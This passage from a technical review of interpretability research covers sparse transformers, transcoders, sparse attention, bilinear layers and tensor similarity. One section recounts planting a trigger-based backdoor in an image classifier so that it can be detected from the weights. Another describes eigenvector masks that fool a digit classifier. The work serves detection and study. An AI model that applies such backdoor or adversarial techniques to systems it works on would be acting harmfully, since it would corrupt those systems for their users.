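The reverse test gave less consistent results. For the prompt "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three units were enough to predict "mirror", but switching them off lowered its probability by less than 10%. The model evidently had other ways to predict the word that the three-unit circuit leaves out.

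### Testing transcoders against the right answer

The units in this model are known and mostly interpretable, so Korznikov and colleagues used them to test methods that usually can't be checked against a correct answer. They trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. These numbers matched the layer's own, so a perfect solution was possible. For each true unit, they then found the feature whose output vector pointed in the most similar direction.

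The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. Random vectors would score about 0.24. The transcoder also had lower error, and it still did better when the number of active features or the training method changed. This supports the argument for imitating a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its output.

The absolute level of similarity is more worrying. A cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, yet the transcoder's error was only about 1% of the output's variance. Rarely active units may lower the average, since there is little data from which to recover them. Even so, a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output almost perfectly with features that differ substantially from the layer's real units. The transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku had much larger errors, and no one knows that model's true units.

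A second experiment did the reverse, compressing the sparse layer into a dense one with 1,024 hidden units. About 20 dense units accounted for 80% of the response to a typical sparse unit, and about 150 sparse units accounted for 80% of a typical dense unit's activity. One dense unit combined four unrelated patterns, including body parts after "own" and expressions of time after "upon". The dense units thus became polysemantic through compression alone, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. The toy models had shown this with artificial features, but these features were learned from text.

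However, children's stories are an easy case, with units that respond to things like loud noises, stones and lessons learned at the end of a story. Korznikov and colleagues say a model this small can't represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world, so it can't show whether units for those would be equally clear.

### Sparse connections

In the Sparse Transformer, each hidden unit still has 256 input weights, nearly all of them nonzero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, focus on making the weights sparse instead. In their sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 weights is nonzero, compared with one in four activations.

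The OpenAI team trained its models on Python code. The models resemble GPT-2 and typically have eight layers and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. After every training step, the procedure sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The number of nonzero weights allowed shrinks gradually over the first half of training, so the model starts dense and becomes sparse.

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right answer. They held everything outside the circuit at its average activation. When sparse and dense models had equal loss on ordinary code, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

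The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One hidden unit in the first feed-forward layer is positive for both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which the model uses to close the string with the matching mark. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person could inspect all of them, including the 32 that this task doesn't use.

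A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, and a later head turns that average into a yes-or-no output. The later head's attention shifts abruptly once the score exceeds that of a fixed alternative, so its softmax supplies the threshold that one might expect from an activation function.

If this explanation is right, the model should fail to close nested lists properly when they are long. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among ten. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This test provides stronger evidence than circuit size, because Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict behaviour on new inputs and checked the prediction on the full model.

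Some circuits were less clean. The components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified description leaves out other components with 1,217 more connections. The researchers think the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance. For more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also did other things.

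Weight sparsity and activation sparsity are partly linked. As Gao and colleagues removed more weights, activations in the residual stream became sparser without any added pressure toward activation sparsity. Adding some activation sparsity helped further, but too much worsened the trade-off between loss and circuit size. Sparse weights also let the models have more active units before those units became polysemantic. Most of the benefit here therefore seems to come from sparse weights, with a smaller contribution from sparse activations.

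Weight-sparse models need far more computation than the other designs do. They use 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, partly because zeros scattered irregularly through a matrix do little to speed up current hardware. Gao and colleagues write that such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights had lower loss and smaller circuits, but the researchers hadn't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the model interpretable.

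They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones instead. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between its activations and those of an existing four-layer dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

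### What single weights are for

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. Small circuits can also mislead, as Drori found with other weight-sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) therefore starts from single weights and examines when each one matters across all kinds of training text.

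Researchers set one of a model's feed-forward weights to zero and record where its predictions change. A language model then writes short Python functions as candidate descriptions of those places. One weight, for example, mattered mostly near words such as "called" and "shouted". To test a description, the researchers restore the weight only where the description applies and measure how much of the lost performance returns. They also test restoring it only where the description doesn't apply.

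Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.001. Restoring it only at the positions its description covers recovers 80% of that increase, and restoring it only at all other positions recovers 10%. The description's score is the lower of 80% and 90% (100% minus 10%), so it scores 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best description scores at least 0.75 and covers no more than half of all positions.

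The abstract gives the share of interpretable weights in sparse models as 12% to 31%. The detailed results, which cover only nonzero weights, depend heavily on how strict the test is:

| Model | One new sample of text | Reliable over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

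Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. By the strict test, weights in the sparse model are about six times as likely to be interpretable as weights in the dense one. Part of the reason may be that each weight in a sparse model does more of the computation. Few weights in the dense models had a large effect on the loss, and a description of a tiny effect is hard to confirm. Among weights with large effects in the sparse models, about a quarter passed the test.

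Most weights still lack a short description, even in models designed to be interpretable. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes in those cases or how it combines with other weights.

### Sparse attention in existing models

All the designs so far require a new model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from a trained one and make its attention sparse by fine-tuning. Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so they multiply each weight by a gate that is either 0 or 1:

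output_i = Σ_j G_ij A_ij v_j

The gate G_ij is open with probability σ(q_i · k_j). Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss below a chosen target. The pressure to close gates automatically increases when the loss is below the target and eases when the loss is above it.

| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Rise in perplexity | Connections left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
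| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.501 | 2.1% | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.287 | 4.8% | 0.44% |

The abstract says this retains the original loss, which slightly overstates the result. But the reduction is large. In a 64-token text, the length Draye and colleagues used for GPT-2, an average head keeps fewer than ten connections between tokens, so at most positions it attends to no tokens. They don't rescale the remaining weights after closing gates, so a head can contribute nothing when it has nothing useful to add, as it can with Qiu and colleagues' output gate. Much of the attention that disappeared may previously have gone to attention sinks.

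Circuits also became simpler. In the sparse models, up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. On a copying task, the heads that remained in GPT-2 showed the regular pattern of induction heads.

Of these methods, this one takes the least compute to apply to a large model, because it needs only fine-tuning. For OLMo-7B, the researchers trained only a small set of low-rank changes to the weights. The method also helps with a weakness of attribution graphs, in which dozens of heads may carry one feature's influence on another. Removing most of the connections makes it easier to find the heads responsible and investigate why they attended where they did.

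The sparsity applies only to the movement of information between tokens. The feed-forward layers have as many active units as before, and the training doesn't encourage those units to have clearer meanings. Draye and colleagues still rely on cross-layer transcoders to describe what these layers compute, so the transcoders' errors carry over into their graphs.

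## Layers whose nonlinearity is a product

Each hidden unit in a bilinear layer is the product of two linear projections. The units have no on/off states, and all of them can contribute to every output, so a single formula describes the layer for all inputs. In a sparse model, by contrast, the set of active units changes from one input to the next. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed bilinear layers because they would let researchers extend Elhage and colleagues' analysis of attention-only transformers to models with feed-forward layers.

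### A table of pairs

The output of a bilinear layer is W₂(Wx ⊙ Vx). If we multiply out the matrices, output number k becomes

y_k = Σ_i Σ_j B_kij x_i x_j, with B_kij = Σ_h (W₂)_kh W_hi V_hj

where h runs over the hidden units. B is a third-order tensor, which is a table with three indices instead of a matrix's two. It has one entry for each output and each pair of inputs. With 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units, the layer has 3.1 million weights and the tensor has 134 million entries.

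That is too many to read, but a researcher often cares about only one direction u in the output, such as the direction that raises the logit for the digit 5. Adding up the tensor's slices, weighted by the entries of u, leaves a single matrix Q, and the output along u is xᵀQx. Since x_i x_j equals x_j x_i, replacing Q_ij and Q_ji with their average changes nothing. This makes Q symmetric, and every symmetric matrix has eigenvectors e_i at right angles to each other, with real eigenvalues λ_i. The output along u is then

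u · y = Σ_i λ_i (e_i · x)²

For example, if the output is the product ab, then Q has zeros on the diagonal and 1/2 in the other two places. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues 1/2 and −1/2, so the formula gives

ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4

For a = 2 and b = 3, this is 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. When either a or b is 0, the two squares cancel, so the output is zero unless both features are present.

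In the larger layer, this turns a sum of 2,048 products into a sum of at most 512 squares. Unlike freezing a nonlinearity, this is exact for every input. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few squares may be enough. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) introduced this method, and *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) tested it more widely.

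### Reading an image classifier

The main tests used classifiers with one bilinear layer, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. In these classifiers, each eigenvector can be drawn as an image. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part of the digit. Negative eigenvectors mostly respond to strokes that would make the image a different digit.

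Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors were also similar across networks trained from different random initial weights, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

In another test, the correct answer was known. A network had to say whether an image resembled one particular picture of a "1" or that picture's negative. Other researchers had worked out this rule from an ordinary network, but they needed the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector looked like the target picture. A single eigenvector can cover both cases because (e · x)² is large whether the image matches e or −e. The network also needed biases to set the threshold for a match. Adding constants b and c to the two projections gives

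(w · x + b)(v · x + c) = (w · x)(v · x) + c(w · x) + b(v · x) + bc

so the layer can also compute linear and constant terms.

Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to fool a classifier. Eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so adding the one for "3" to an image can also activate those for other digits. Suppose two eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Moving the input along the first also activates the second, but moving it along (1, −0.75) activates only the first, because 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. They found such directions with a pseudoinverse and used them to build masks without running the network or training anything. The masks lowered accuracy much more than randomly shuffled versions did, and steered the errors towards the chosen digit.

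In a network trained without added noise, some eigenvectors had large values at the edge of the image, where pixels are rarely on. This is a sign of overfitting, and masks confined to those pixels fooled the network. Examining the weights therefore revealed a weakness that ordinary test images would rarely trigger.

### Language needs features first

In a one-layer language model, tokens can serve as the features. Pearce and colleagues trained such a model on TinyStories and looked at which pairs of tokens predict a quotation mark. Each pair consists of the current token and a token supplied by an attention head. For one head, 99 of the 100 largest weights paired a verb such as "say" or "shout" with a comma or colon.

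Deeper models have no such ready-made list of features, so Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features before and after the bilinear layer in a six-layer TinyStories model. This weakens the claim that the method works from weights alone, because the autoencoders are trained on text and make errors. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of features. With 2,048 input features, each output feature has about 2.1 million possible pairs, although only 30 features are active on any one token, so at most 465 pairs are active at once.

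Their best example is a feature that promotes words such as "good" after "not". If the story so far makes "bad" likely, "not" should make "good" likely instead. The feature's matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, and works much like the product ab. A feature for negative sentiment activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions nearly cancel. When a negation feature is also active, the positive eigenvector's contribution is larger. An approximation using only these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's real activation, or 0.76 counting only the places where the feature was active. They chose this circuit because it was clear, so it doesn't show what a typical circuit looks like.

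A broader test covered this model and two larger ones, with 162 and 335 million parameters, trained on web text. For most output features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 on tokens where the feature was active. A correlation of 0.75 leaves about 44% of the variance unexplained. The result also depends on how long the autoencoder is trained. Training one for 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error only fell from 0.17 to 0.15.

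Eigenvectors can also fail to separate features in superposition. Suppose an output is the sum of two squares, (f₁ · x)² + (f₂ · x)², where the features are f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The eigenvectors must be at right angles, but these features are not. The eigenvectors point along f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, with eigenvalues of 1.6 and 0.4. Together they describe the output exactly, but each mixes the two features.

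In the one-layer language model, the strongest positive eigenvector for the word "swim" seems to mix contexts in this way. It responds to "love to", which any verb could follow, and to text about putting on clothes, probably because "swim" is also the start of "swimsuit".

### Stacks of bilinear layers

The degree can double with each layer, so twelve bilinear layers can produce a polynomial of degree 4,096, with too many terms to list. Repeating the eigenvector method layer by layer doesn't help, because each eigenvector in one layer leads to a new set in the layer before. With 768 dimensions and twelve layers, that makes about 4 × 10³⁴ eigenvectors for a single output.

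The usual reply is that researchers can calculate useful properties of the polynomial without writing it out. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues did this in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) for a classifier with three bilinear layers, trained on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset). The classifier's full tensor would have about 256⁸, or 1.8 × 10¹⁹, entries for each output, but the three layers that define it have only about 400,000 weights.

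The algorithm first rewrites the layers so that the directions between them are at right angles, without changing what the network computes. It then ranks the directions between each pair of layers by how much they contribute to the tensor of the whole network, and removes the lowest-ranked ones. Removing about 70% of the directions didn't lower the network's accuracy from 85%.

Analysing each layer separately misses this structure. Analysed that way, the four connections between successive parts of the network seemed to use about 83, 166, 101 and 229 dimensions, but in the context of the whole network they used about 2, 3, 13 and 6. After the rewriting, about 90% of the first two layers consisted of products with the constant input, which are linear, so most of the nonlinear computation was in the last layer. Dooms and colleagues could trace that layer's eigenvectors back to the image, where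 they looked like digits.

According to the abstract, these networks match the accuracy of ordinary ones, but in the results they score 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points below ReLU networks at every depth from one to four layers. The algorithm's running time also grows with the fourth power of the width. Running it on a network with 4,096 dimensions would take about 65,000 times as much computation per layer as on this one, which has 256, and memory would become a problem before computation did.

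### Attention as a product of two patterns

For a whole transformer to be a polynomial, attention has to lose its softmax. Bilinear attention computes two sets of queries and keys and multiplies the scores:

A_ij = (q_i · k_j)(q′_i · k′_j)

The output is still Σ_j A_ij v_j, but the weights need not be positive or sum to one. The four vectors in A_ij and the value v_j each contribute one factor of the input, so the output has degree 5. A block with bilinear attention and a bilinear feed-forward layer can multiply the degree by ten, so twelve such blocks could reach a degree of a trillion.

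If the two patterns are the same, bilinear attention is the squared term in Mongaras and Larson's series for the exponential. Either way, it is linear attention on pairwise products of entries, so its score matrix has rank at most d_k². For heads of dimension 128, this limit is 16,384 instead of 128, so it constrains the matrix only when the text is longer than 16,384 tokens. Beyond that length, bilinear attention can also need less computation than softmax attention.

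Selectivity may be a problem much sooner. In the earlier example, one match has a score of 10, and the other 999 tokens have scores of 1 or −1 and unrelated values. If both patterns give these scores, the match gets a weight of 100 and the other values add up to a vector of length about 32. The signal is then about three times as large as the noise, which is much better than with raw scores but far below the factor of 360 with the exponential.

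### Do two networks compute the same function?

Comparing the weights of two ordinary networks doesn't reliably show whether they compute the same function. Comparing their outputs covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, propose a measure for polynomial networks called tensor similarity. For two networks f and g, it is

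E[f(x) · g(x)] / √(E[‖f(x)‖²] · E[‖g(x)‖²])

where E is the average over inputs made of independent standard normal numbers. For polynomials, the weights determine this average exactly, so no sampling is necessary. The score is 1 only if one function is a positive multiple of the other.

For example, suppose one hidden unit has the projections a and b, and another has b and a. Both compute ab, so their tensor similarity is 1. Comparing the projections in order, a with b and b with a, would give a similarity of 0.

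To test the measure, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted a backdoor in a one-layer SVHN classifier. They stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelled those images "9". The attack then worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on normal test images stayed at 81%. They compared checkpoints from before and after the backdoor, and calculated how much more similar checkpoints were within each period than across the two:

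| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Weights compared directly | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected the change without any images, and looking at each output separately pointed to the right digit. Testing with the diamond gave a clearer signal but required knowing the trigger already. Tensor similarity needs a clean version of the network for comparison, and harmless retraining could also change the score. In another experiment, the score for "9" dropped when the network trained without that digit and recovered when the digit was added back to the training data.

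For deep networks, the paper avoids building the full tensor by going through the layers in order and computing, at each layer, a small matrix of inner products between the two networks' hidden directions. This is fast, but it treats the symmetry of each layer separately, which weakens the guarantee. For example, one network could compute a²b² by squaring a and b and multiplying the results, while another multiplies a by b and squares the product. The two agree on every input, but the published layer-by-layer calculation gives them a similarity of 0. A low score therefore doesn't prove that two deep networks differ, though a score of 1 still proves that they compute the same function up to scale.

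The largest network in these experiments was a language model with two layers of bilinear attention, no feed-forward layers and 2.9 million parameters. Tensor similarity revealed distinct stages in its training, whereas the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest.

### Normalization

Dividing by the length of a vector isn't a polynomial operation, so ordinary normalization breaks the scheme. But leaving normalization out is risky. Doubling the input of a bilinear layer without biases quadruples its output, and doubling the input of a plain stack of twelve such layers would multiply the output by 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. Skip connections and biases add lower-degree terms, but large activations would still grow very fast.

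Dooms and colleagues divide by an average over many training examples, which is constant after training and can be merged into a neighbouring matrix. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' language model scales the whole sequence just before the output matrix, using one number computed from the first token. Both solutions work in small networks. A third option might be to train with normalization and remove it afterwards, as Baroni and colleagues did with GPT-2's LayerNorm. This may be harder in a deep polynomial, whose activations can grow in a way that GPT-2's don't.

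### What bilinear models cost

Shazeer had already found that bilinear feed-forward layers perform similarly to SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues repeated the comparison with six-layer models trained on TinyStories. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.321 for SwiGLU, which reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less training. Each bilinear step was faster, so with equal training time the gap nearly disappeared, with a loss of 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.336 for SwiGLU. A more efficient implementation of SwiGLU could remove this speed advantage.

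Logan Riggs Smith, a senior author of the tensor similarity paper, also tested bilinear attention. He trained four models with about 500 million parameters on web text, covering each combination of SwiGLU or bilinear feed-forward layers with softmax or bilinear attention. He compared how long they took to reach a loss of 3.0. The choice of feed-forward layer made almost no difference. Models with bilinear attention took slightly longer, and the fully bilinear model needed about 4% more batches of data.

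The true difference between bilinear and softmax attention is less certain than that figure suggests. Bilinear attention has twice as many query and key matrices, which gave those models about 10% more parameters. Riggs also assumed that a step takes equally long with either kind of attention, but softmax ran faster in practice because its code was specially optimized. He estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse than softmax and 10% better.

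At about the size of GPT-2 Small, the bilinear variants did much worse. Riggs suspects this is because others had tuned the training code for softmax attention at that size. If so, the better result at 500 million parameters doesn't show that bilinear models improve faster with scale. The larger models also kept RMSNorm and normalized their queries and keys, so they weren't polynomials. The runs support the claim that bilinear components can perform well, but they don't test the polynomial networks that the exact methods require.

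### Converting existing models

A less compute-intensive approach is to make a trained SwiGLU model bilinear. The SiLU in its gate is the function z · σ(βz) with β = 1. At β = 0, this function is z/2, which is linear, so lowering β to zero makes the layer bilinear. Pearce and colleagues did this with TinyLlama-1.1B in the earlier of their two papers. Lowering β gradually led to the same loss as setting it to zero immediately.

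| Feed-forward layers | Fine-tuning tokens | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | none | 2.559 |
| SwiGLU | 105 million | 2.294 |
| Bilinear | 105 million | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500 million | 2.354 |

The bilinear version has a lower loss than the original model only because fine-tuning adapted it to the test data. After equal fine-tuning, its perplexity was 17% higher than the SwiGLU version's. After 500 million tokens the gap was about 6%, and the bilinear model was still improving while the SwiGLU model had levelled off. In the later paper, after both versions were fine-tuned on 400 million tokens, the gap in loss was about 0.05, or 5% in perplexity.

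A conversion like this seems necessary, because Whipp's 16 products explained little of what ordinary feed-forward layers compute beyond a linear map. But the conversion may change the circuits a researcher wanted to study. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the bilinear version as well as studying it.

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, analyze a model's activations without changing the model. Their autoencoder uses features of the form (l · x)(r · x), where l and r are learned vectors, and is trained to reconstruct all pairwise products of the activations. Combinations of these features can describe curved shapes that a single direction can't. One combination arranges the first digits of years in a circle. The method describes how a model represents things, but not how a feed-forward layer computes them.

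Nobody in this line of work has trained a bilinear language model from scratch at the scale of a modern commercial one. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that even if such models perform worse, they would still be useful for testing interpretability methods. Riggs thinks small bilinear models could be useful for tasks where reliability matters more than general ability. Both uses depend on explaining how a deep bilinear network works, but so far the experiments with tensor similarity have mostly detected that a network changed, without identifying the components responsible.
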